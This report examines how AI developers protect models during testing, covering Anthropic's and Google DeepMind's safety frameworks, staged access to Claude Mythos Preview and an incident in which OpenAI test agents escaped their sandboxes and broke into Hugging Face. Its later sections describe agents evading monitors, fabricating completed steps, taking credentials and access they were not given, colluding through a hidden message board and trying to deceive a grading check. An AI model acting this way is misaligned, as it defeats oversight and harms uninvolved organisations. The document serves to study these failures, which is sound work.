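A revision that took effect on May 14, 2025, shortly before the release, widened the standard's exclusions for insiders. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. The revision excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones, whom Anthropic defined as people with standing access to systems that process the weights or the ability to request temporary access. The standard therefore did not cover the people best placed to steal the model. Anthropic argued that the weapons risk it feared required many people to gain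 access to an unprotected model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft. This argument is reasonable for a released model but weaker for reduced-safeguard testing, when staff work with a version that has no filters.

Anthropic left the strongest outside attackers out of the scope of ASL-3 security because it assumed further testing would confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. For Opus 4, it reached that conclusion by ruling out ASL-4. But nobody knows whether the assumption holds until the tests are finished, so ASL-3 security is not a fully cautious default for an unassessed model.

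For deployment, Anthropic added filters that check both users' messages and the model's output and block a narrow range of harmful content, initially limited to biological weapons. Their main purpose was to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic let vetted organisations have some of the filters switched off.

Anthropic later discovered that its filters had not covered all use of its models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on Anthropic's own report of the same name, notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filtering and retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the unfiltered conversations were with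 contractors. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so the gap was less serious than switching the filters off for everyone. Still, Anthropic had believed for months that a safeguard was in place when it was not, and a developer could make the same mistake about whether a test is isolated.

### What protected Opus 4 during its tests

Before its test results came in, Opus 4 had to meet at least ASL-2, the minimum for every Anthropic model. Anthropic may well have been protecting it more strongly by then, since it was already building the ASL-3 controls. But in its account, Anthropic describes activating ASL-3 as part of the launch and does not specify which controls were working when testers first ran the model.

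The policy's rules on capability assessment also don't specify how to isolate a model during a test. They do require testing with reduced safeguards, and testers must also consider the tools, further training and expert prompting available to a realistic attacker. Anthropic aimed to finish the tests and reach a decision within about a month of finding that a model was notably more capable. During that month, its staff could be working with a version more dangerous than the one it planned to release, while the policy guaranteed only ASL-2 security.

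Part of the ASL-3 deployment standard does apply to testers. Anthropic may share a version with reduced safeguards with trusted users if other controls, such as vetting, secure access, monitoring and incident response plans, give equivalent assurance. These controls mainly guard against misuse by testers. They do not specify which networks the model may reach, or what should happen if it escapes its sandbox.

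The policy's emergency measures are strong, but they apply only once Anthropic has determined that a model needs ASL-3. For the first model to approach a threshold, this happens only after the assessment. If Anthropic can't meet the standard immediately, it can store the weights on a separate isolated network. If no temporary measure is good enough, it must delete them. It must also pause the training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security is in place.

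The policy also had no threshold for hacking, the skill that would probably most help a model escape from a sandbox. A model could therefore have become very good at hacking without triggering any requirement to isolate it more strictly. Anthropic listed sophisticated cyberattacks as a capability to investigate, and allowed itself to test for it before or after release. This may have seemed reasonable in 2025, because models were closer to the weapons threshold and hacking skills are also useful for defence.

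Anthropic has since paid more attention to the test environment. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has separate sections on review before internal use and on sandboxing during training and evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes moving its high-risk internal hacking tests to stronger isolation. The company had found configuration errors in its sandboxes that models had used, though none had led to a breach of outside systems. It also paused some of the riskier training environments for unreleased models for several weeks while it built new monitoring.

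### Safety buffers

Provisional levels deal with uncertainty that remains after a test. Developers also use safety frameworks to get a warning before a model becomes dangerous. They set the test to trigger at a level of ability below the dangerous one, and repeat it often enough to catch a model between the two levels. The gap between those levels is called the safety buffer.

Developers often measure this distance in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. If a new model performs as well as the old one would have with four times the training compute, effective compute has grown fourfold. Anthropic's earlier policy called for a sixfold buffer. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further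 training after the main run).

Suppose that models become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the warning comes at 100 units. The developer's current model is at 90 units and has passed its test. Whether the warning comes before a model is dangerous depends on how much the next model improves before someone tests it.

| Growth before the next test | Effective compute at that test | Outcome |
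|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 360 | The warning triggers, and the model is still below the danger level |
| 6 times | 540 | The warning triggers with very little room left |
| 9 times | 810 | The warning triggers after the model has passed the danger level |

In the last case, the test works as designed but comes too late, because a single training run has taken the model from below the warning level to above the danger level. There was no finished model in between to test. A buffer reliably gives advance warning only if effective compute grows between tests by a smaller factor than the buffer.

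The developer could instead stop partway through training and test a checkpoint at 360 units. The warning would then trigger before the danger level, but testing the raw checkpoint would not show everything the model could do with fine-tuning and better tools. If these were equivalent to doubling its effective compute, the model would perform like one at 720 units. The developer would therefore need to strengthen protection as soon as the warning came, not at the end of training.

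A ninefold jump in effective compute is plausible. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the example of a year in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple. At that pace, effective compute grows threefold in six months, so tests every six months would fit within a sixfold buffer. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow ninefold in six months (81-fold in a year), and a model could exceed the buffer between tests. Testing every three months would keep growth between tests to threefold, but would leave less time for each round.

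Anthropic had trouble with this trade-off. Its original policy required tests every three months, and it once finished three days late because its staff wanted to elicit the model's abilities better. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. That is a good reason, since a weak test may miss the warning. But doubling the interval also squares the growth between tests, from about 1.7 times to 3 times at a ninefold yearly pace.

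A deeper problem is that nobody knows at what level of effective compute models become dangerous. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, because it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It relied on observation and rough forecasts, and considered the risk minimal as long as abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. It then dropped the sixfold figure from its policy and asked for informal forecasts instead. This was more honest than keeping a number it could not justify, but it made the policy harder for outsiders to check.

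The version of the policy in force for Opus 4 still called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. If a model came out just below a threshold, the official responsible for the policy could limit the next increase to less than fourfold until ASL-3 was in place. This addresses the fault in the example by making the next step smaller when little of the buffer is left.

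Anthropic had an informal warning of this kind before Opus 4. 3.7 Sonnet's modest improvement on weapons-related tasks prompted it to start preparing, and ASL-3 was ready one model later. The required safeguards might not have been ready if 3.7 Sonnet had shown no improvement, or if the next model had improved enough to need ASL-4.

### The company rules in late 2026

Many developers now have similar frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares those of twelve companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also uses capability thresholds. Most of these frameworks tie protection to test results, so they have the same difficulty before the results are in.

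Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) dates from April 17 and was still the latest version listed by the company in late July.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| When testing must happen | A risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and a report on its models every three to six months | A full assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, with a possible exception for low-risk releases, such as to a few trusted testers |
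| Whether internal use counts | Yes, if the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those already analysed | For misuse, deployment safeguards are required only externally; for automated AI research and misalignment, they also cover high-risk internal use |
| Security before the result | No level specifically for unassessed models | Protection throughout development, but no fixed level in the assessment process for a model awaiting its result |

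Neither company commits to finishing a full assessment before its staff start using a model. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, so the deadline depends on when Anthropic makes that judgement, not on when staff start using the model. In its regular reports, Anthropic must also review whether its past decisions to use such models internally still seem reasonable. This may improve later decisions, but it can't protect anyone from the model under review.

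Google DeepMind separates safeguards on how people use a model from security for its weights. Once a model reaches a critical threshold, the company considers security even if the model stays in-house. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, reports that the April revision raised the security standard for misuse risks to cover insider threats and well-resourced non-state attackers. The company may also accept a different level of security if it judges that level adequate, for instance because it matches the protection of similar models elsewhere.

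Google DeepMind has kept the safety buffer, though its assessment rules no longer include the fixed intervals of 2024. It sets alert thresholds to flag a model that may become dangerous before the next full assessment, and it can test more often if progress speeds up. When a model triggers an alert, the company examines how close it is to the critical level. If the company judges that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the old threshold was too cautious, but the people who decide work for the company that wants to continue. The independent analysis also criticises the framework for limited external accountability. Unlike Anthropic, Google DeepMind has a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

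Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, also set protection after an assessment, based on its outcome. If Meta found that a model had reached its "high" risk threshold, it would not release the model and would limit access to a core research team, with security against hacking and theft. At the "critical" threshold, it would stop development and limit access to a small number of experts. The document is more than a year older than the other two, and Meta's rules may have changed since.

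Anthropic has rewritten its policy since Opus 4. The current version, from February 2026, no longer requires it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't show otherwise. For future models, Anthropic prefers to ask for a strong argument that the risk is low, because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid. It also separated what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one company paused while less careful competitors continued, those competitors would set the pace and the careful company would lose its influence.

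This argument has some merit, particularly for measures that would stop a company from developing new models at all, but it is much less convincing for the protection of early tests. A developer that isolates its tests properly may lose some time and money, but it can still train and release models, and the isolation reduces the danger from its own model whatever its competitors do. Anthropic could have kept a provisional rule for this stage while loosening its commitments to pause.

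Without such a rule, more depends on judgement inside the company. Anthropic asked its model Claude to review the August 2026 risk report, and according to The Next Web, the review disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the risk level. Disagreement is expected when the evidence is ambiguous, and it may well lead to a better decision. But the 2025 policy set in advance what to do in that case, so those who favoured more protection did not have to persuade their colleagues.

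Anthropic is free to take stronger precautions than the current policy requires. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Such a pause keeps a new model from the public, but it does not determine how strictly Anthropic isolates the model while its staff train, test and use it.

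## Claude Mythos Preview: widening access in stages

With staged access, a developer gives a new model to a small group before deciding whether to give it to a larger group. If the developer has underestimated the model, fewer people can misuse it. Each group also uses the model in ways the testers did not think of, which gives the developer better evidence for its next decision.

How much a developer learns from each stage depends on who the early users are. Fifty carefully chosen security teams can find out how good a model is at hacking, but the developer can learn little from their good behaviour about what criminals would do with it.

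OpenAI staged the release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, mainly because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce misleading text. It published the smallest of four versions in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Each step was irreversible because anyone could download the weights. *Claude Mythos*, by the blogger thezvi, attributes the delay to general precaution, since OpenAI did not know what it had. Anthropic had much more specific evidence of danger when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

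Anthropic widened access to Mythos Preview and its successor in several steps. The successor has two versions, Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners and Claude Fable 5 for the public.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the model | Main protection against misuse or damage |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours in February | A small testing group | No use in the company's internal coding agents |
| From February 24 | Anthropic's staff more widely | Automated monitoring |
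| Announced April 7 | About 50 partner organisations | Vetting, terms limiting use to cybersecurity, monitoring |
| Announced June 2 | About 150 more organisations | As above, with security requirements to meet before access |
| June 9 | The public (Fable 5) and existing partners (Mythos 5) | For Fable 5, filters that divert risky requests to a weaker model |

### From the first review to internal use

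Besides the early signs of strong ability that prompted the 24-hour review, Anthropic had seen Mythos Preview begin to game its training. In February, Anthropic undid three days of training after the model started writing notes to a "reviewer", even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. The model had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint saved before the model learned these habits.

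Anthropic introduced the review because it worried that a misaligned model might act against the company from inside its systems. Specialists in alignment, security and the inner workings of models replayed a week of real staff requests to coding agents. They also checked whether the model was hiding dangerous abilities, and tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

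The model refused to help with either theft, even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes made up steps and claimed to have completed them. Research leaders reviewed the team's recommendation and allowed wider internal use.

Anthropic then saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions of the model. The model searched for login credentials that nobody had given it, and published internal material that an employee had not wanted to make public. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, it shut down similar evaluations belonging to other staff. An early version also reached the internet from a restricted environment, in a test that asked it to try. Anthropic thinks the model was pursuing its assigned tasks recklessly and had no hidden goal. But the company admits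 it did not know how risky these versions were when it first gave them to staff.

The review had little chance of catching such rare behaviour. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's responses during internal use. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, testers who examined 1,000 independent responses would have about a 10% chance of seeing even one case. They would need about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance, and far more for behaviours ten times rarer, such as the model's attempts to hide what it had done. Anthropic's automated testing tool was also poor at imitating very long working sessions, in which the worst incidents occurred.

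Staging contributed to the problem because Anthropic kept the testing group small to limit possible damage, and a small group gives the model less varied work. For future models, Anthropic plans to rehearse the review on earlier checkpoints and run more tests inside the software that staff use. This should help, especially if the tests run on an isolated copy of the company's systems, where the model can do long and varied work without damaging the real ones. A review longer than 24 hours would probably help too.

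### Project Glasswing

Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available, largely because of its hacking ability. In the weeks before the announcement, the company had used the model to find thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. The decision seems sensible, but it depended on the judgement of the people in charge, and a company with similar rules could have released the model on the same evidence.

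Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a programme to give Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that could use it for defence. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this a "differential access program", because it favours certain users as well as limiting their number. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers had models of similar ability. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, so the restriction could give defenders only limited extra time.

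The partners used the model with fewer safeguards than the public would later get. Anthropic monitored their use for signs of hacking, from creating computer worms to ordinary searches for flaws. It did not block these requests, because defenders often need to do the same things as attackers, and relied instead on vetting and contract terms. It also urged partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause damage that was hard to reverse.

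Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks by April 7. A small pilot with outside partners had found no serious incidents of the model misbehaving. This is weak evidence, because such incidents were rare even in Anthropic's much heavier internal use.

Anthropic restricted access to vetted organisations, but a handful of people in a private online chat gained access on the day of the announcement, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access when the story appeared about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems and, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted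 Mythos AI model*, had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access. He also inferred that China must already have gained access, but this is speculation. His point about numbers is sound, although the weak spot in this case was apparently a contractor, so a shorter list of partners might not have helped. A developer that counts only the organisations on its list will underestimate how many people can reach the model.

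The group reportedly had access to a running model, and there was no report that anyone had copied the weights. Anthropic could therefore still shut the group out once it knew about them. But monitoring for dangerous requests may not catch intruders who make only harmless ones, so the developer also has to check who is using the model.

### How much more capable the model was

Anthropic had a commercial interest in presenting its model as exceptionally powerful, so outside tests matter. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22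 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had a way in, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model's performance was still improving at the largest budget tested, 100 million tokens, so the results understate what an attacker with more money could achieve. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), interpreted AISI's findings as showing a meaningful improvement that came mainly from linking many steps into a complete attack. The model was not dramatically better than its predecessors on individual tasks.

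The most thorough outside review is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 11, 2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI distinguished between finding a flaw and developing an exploit, which is a way to use the flaw. It combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the same trend.

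It was less clear whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 major organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so people may have found more flaws because they were searching harder. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, used Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Their lead developer saw no evidence that it was better than the AI tools they had used before. ASD noted that researchers had used cheap models, whose weights anyone can download, to reproduce many of Mythos Preview's techniques for finding flaws.

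The restriction would be hard to justify by the model's ability to find flaws alone if much cheaper models could do similar work. The evidence on exploits, which turn a known flaw into an attack, is considerably stronger.

Epoch AI also found that an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was much weaker at hacking than the version that partners received in April, and about as good as GPT-5.5. Some of the first public comparisons had used the early checkpoint, which made the model look less exceptional. For example, Mythos Preview failed a simulated attack on industrial control systems in AISI's first assessment, but AISI later reported that the April version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. A developer that widens access to a model while still training it therefore has to repeat its tests, because the earlier results may come from a noticeably weaker version.

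### Fable 5 for the public, Mythos 5 for partners

In April, Anthropic said it would make models this capable generally available only once it had better safeguards. It planned to introduce those safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model, so that it could find their faults at lower risk. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. The company wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either.

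One week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and said its safeguards were now robust enough. It had been working on them for months and had doubled the number of people assigned to the problem in the month before launch, so the safeguards may have been close to ready on June 2. But the launch announcement includes no result from that week that would explain the change, so it is hard for outsiders to judge what evidence led to the decision.

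Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. In Fable 5, filters screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the filters to be overcautious and reported that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. For Mythos 5, Anthropic lifted the hacking safeguards and gave access to the existing Glasswing partners. It also began storing records of all use of both models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

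The evidence for releasing Fable 5 had to come mostly from tests of its filters. Glasswing partners had used Mythos Preview without filters that blocked hacking requests, so their experience showed what the model could do but not how well the filters would work. To test the filters, Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who could defeat them. None found a universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. AISI made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing, which suggests that a determined expert with more time might succeed. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks completely, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch.

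Three days after the launch, the US government restricted access to both models by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's filters. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company objected that one narrow bypass was not a good reason to withdraw a widely used model.

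Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that much weaker models could find the same flaws Fable 5 had found in the Amazon report. If so, the bypass had not exposed the abilities that made the model dangerous. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless programming requests. After government approval on June 26, some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

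The suspension showed that a developer can withdraw a model quickly if it has kept the weights private. It also cut off the defenders Anthropic had created the restricted version for, though the reported bypass involved only the public version. Separate rules for each group of users would have allowed a narrower response.

In October, Anthropic introduced three tiers of restricted access for security professionals, who apply for the tier that suits their work. It moved the Glasswing partners into one of these tiers. OpenAI also limited access to the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra.

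### The security programme and what it missed

In early April, more than a month after staff began using Mythos Preview, Anthropic started a company-wide programme to strengthen its defences. It had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its security. The model was valuable enough to attract well-resourced thieves, and staff were running autonomous agents on a scale the existing controls were not built for.

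Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, reassigned some researchers, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. The company reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems holding the weights. It also required internal services to verify each other's identity and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

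Blocking outbound traffic by default helps against both theft and a model's own unauthorised actions. Staff have to approve each connection a task needs, instead of listing every connection that might be dangerous. If they forget to approve one, the task will probably fail and someone will notice, whereas a dangerous connection left off a list of blocked ones would stay open without anyone knowing.

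In the same month, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month, because it had been creating environments faster than it could check them. It found faults in more than 10% of the environments in use, including broken tasks and tasks that rewarded cheating. The company suspects that such faults teach models to pursue a goal by harmful means.

Anthropic says this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. It monitored some high-risk tests live, but automated systems generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. Blocking traffic from Anthropic's own clusters could not protect tests that ran on other organisations' computers. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems from an outside evaluator's environment, and in August AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions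 in AISI's tests.

Staged access could not have prevented this, because it controls who uses a model and these testers were authorised. It works best against misuse by outsiders. The developer's own staff and test systems always run the model first, when the least is known about it, often with reduced safeguards and valuable systems nearby.

There are still good reasons to start with staff. They can recognise and report odd behaviour, and the company can monitor everything they do with the model. Most of the damage from the early Mythos Preview incidents also fell on Anthropic. But these advantages depend on the monitoring working. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's August disclosures included a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

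The same disclosures describe a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that Anthropic intended only for internal use. Such a model is never released to partners or the public, who might discover what the staff had missed. Its developer can still proceed in stages by starting the model in a sandbox without internet access, then adding internal tools and network connections as evidence comes in. Anthropic did this briefly during the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, when it kept the model out of its coding agents until the first results were ready.

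## OpenAI's July 2026 cyber tests and the intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking hacking tests got past their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation from start to finish on their own. OpenAI had seen warning signs since May but still had not isolated the models strictly enough.

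### What OpenAI was testing

OpenAI wanted to measure the limits of its models' hacking ability so that it could choose suitable safeguards. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark that Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) introduced in May. The benchmark has 898 tasks based on real flaws in widely used software. Each task gives an agent (a running copy of a model that works with software tools) a program with a known flaw. The agent has to turn the flaw into a working attack and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. With safeguards disabled and two hours per task, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120. The slightly older GPT-5.4 solved only 54, so OpenAI had reason to expect its next models to do considerably better.

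The July tests included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was about to release widely, and a research model for internal use only. The research model was similar in scale to Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be very persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI ran both without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, and gave some agents far more tokens for reasoning than its products allow.

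Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access. Because many tasks require extra software, the agents could install it through a shared internal service that was connected to the internet. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that these controls "balanced security and utility" given its understanding of the threat at the time.

This arrangement would keep the agents off the internet only if they could not take over the shared service. OpenAI was therefore assuming a limit on the agents' hacking ability in a test meant to measure that ability.

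### What OpenAI knew and decided

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI had seen | What it did about isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | No change reported |
| June 27 | A security alert traced to an ExploitGym run | Let the run continue |
| July 5–6 | Agents in control of the shared service | Took the service offline and rebuilt it with tighter access |
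| July 7 | The known flaw blocked | Resumed the cyber tests |
| July 11–13 | Nothing, while agents were inside Hugging Face's systems | No change |
| July 19–20 | A new alert, then evidence of a link to Hugging Face | Stopped ExploitGym and cut off outbound connections |
| July 25 | The research model's leading role | Halted all training and use of that model |

The first signs appeared during training in May, when agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another in the shared service. By May 26, some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed both at about that time. The research model was one of several that OpenAI began training in May and June, and OpenAI describes no assessment of its hacking ability from this period. But agents had already defeated the isolation, which is better evidence of whether it was strong enough than a benchmark score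 would be.

OpenAI knew more about Sol. In a June preview, it placed Sol below Critical, the highest cyber threshold in its safety framework. Sol had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not turned them into a complete attack on its own. OpenAI cautioned that such thresholds could not capture every way of using a model or combining it with other tools.

Outside tests of Sol were fairly reassuring about its abilities. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GPT-5.5 could already find the most severe flaws that Sol found. METR (2026) did not expect Sol to be far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks, but struggled to measure it because the model tried to cheat. Once METR discarded the cheating attempts, its estimate of the length of task Sol could handle ranged from 13 to 11,400 hours. The cheating is probably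 more important than the ability results for choosing an isolation level, because a model that looks for shortcuts may also look for them outside its sandbox.

On June 27, an alert led security staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Agents had gained administrator control of the service the day before, but responders found evidence of this only on July 5, after heavy agent activity had crashed the service.

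The responders then took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw. Those leading the response did not know about the message board, though the team in May and the staff on call in June had both seen it. They treated the episode as a break-in at one service and lacked the evidence that agents had been evading their isolation for weeks.

OpenAI still had good reason to choose stricter isolation before resuming the tests. It knew the agents had exploited a previously unknown flaw, because it reported the flaw to the software's maker on July 6. The agents had therefore got past the kind of barrier that separated them from the internet. OpenAI repaired the barrier but kept the same basic arrangement, which would work only if the agents could not find another flaw.

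Cyber tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet shortly after midnight UTC. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later examined the incident. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents after the restart, and that many ran for several days. With so many attempts, the agents were likely to find even an obscure weakness.

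While these tests were running, OpenAI released the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its full assessment of Sol. The card, dated July 9, rates the model High but not Critical in cybersecurity, because Sol had been unable to carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. It also reports that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user had not asked for, though Sol rarely did so.

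Two days later, agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. They ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Sol agents took part, but they mostly built on what agents running the research model had already found, so the incident does not prove that the rating was wrong for Sol working alone. The rating was still a poor guide in the test environment, where Sol could use the discoveries of a more capable model.

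Hugging Face detected the intrusion, cut off access on July 13 and disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. Meanwhile, agents had moved on to OpenAI's internal systems and gained administrator control of a research cluster, which set off the July 19 alert. Some of the agents involved that day were running another unreleased model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra. They used material left behind by earlier agents to regain control of the shared service, so shutting down only the first model would not have ended the problem.

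On July 20, the two companies compared the stolen credentials and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and blocked it from running again. It initially denied research workloads all outbound network access, required stronger sandboxes, and eventually removed the shared service from the environment. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on July 21, it acknowledged that the new controls would slow research. Presumably, its earlier controls had been looser partly to avoid this.

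OpenAI reported by July 23 that it had shut down the research model's whole family and locked the weights. On July 25 it halted all training and use of the model and its derivatives, but it missed one checkpoint, which it shut down on July 29. To stop a model quickly, a developer needs to know where every copy is running.

### A model that was never meant for release

About 95% of the agents involved ran the research model, according to Wijk and colleagues. OpenAI first called it a "pre-release model", then clarified a week later that it was a prototype the company had never intended to release. A safety assessment tied to release would therefore not have covered it. The July 9 system card covered only the GPT-5.6 models that customers would use.

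A rule based on training compute might not have singled out the research model either, since it was about as large as Sol. It differed in how OpenAI had trained it. Persistence and collaboration, which are useful for long research projects, also helped the agents keep looking for weaknesses and share what they found. Only a few staff used the model, but this did little to limit what the agents could reach.

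A week after the disclosure, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that models are now capable in so many dimensions that one can lose track of any one of them. This plausibly explains how a company could underestimate a model, but it is also a good reason to isolate research models strictly before anyone has measured their capabilities.

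OpenAI has since encrypted the research model and withdrawn it from research. The outside investigators could not run it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the investigators have to infer the model's abilities from records of what it did. Testing the model again in much stricter isolation could show how much of the intrusion depended on its skill and how much on the number of agents working together.

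### Tasks that no model had solved

Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved.

Some of this difference may be due to time. An agent that solves its task stops, while one that is stuck can continue until its budget runs out. OpenAI found that the more reasoning agents did, the more likely they were to join the message board. But agents also changed their approach when they got stuck, rarely giving up and turning to increasingly unauthorised methods. One agent started the main message board after several hours, when it had concluded that its task was impossible and wanted help.

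Many of the tasks really were impossible, because not every software flaw can be turned into an attack. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the tasks, or roughly 270 to 360, are impossible. That is more than the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. One possible explanation is that OpenAI's scoring accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it, so some models may have received credit for impossible tasks by cheating.

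The agents did not know how OpenAI scored the tasks. They soon worked out the correct flags by a shortcut and could have submitted them for full marks. But some had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on whether the agent used the intended flaw. They spent days trying to deceive this check, which OpenAI's version did not include. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that these efforts did not improve their scores.

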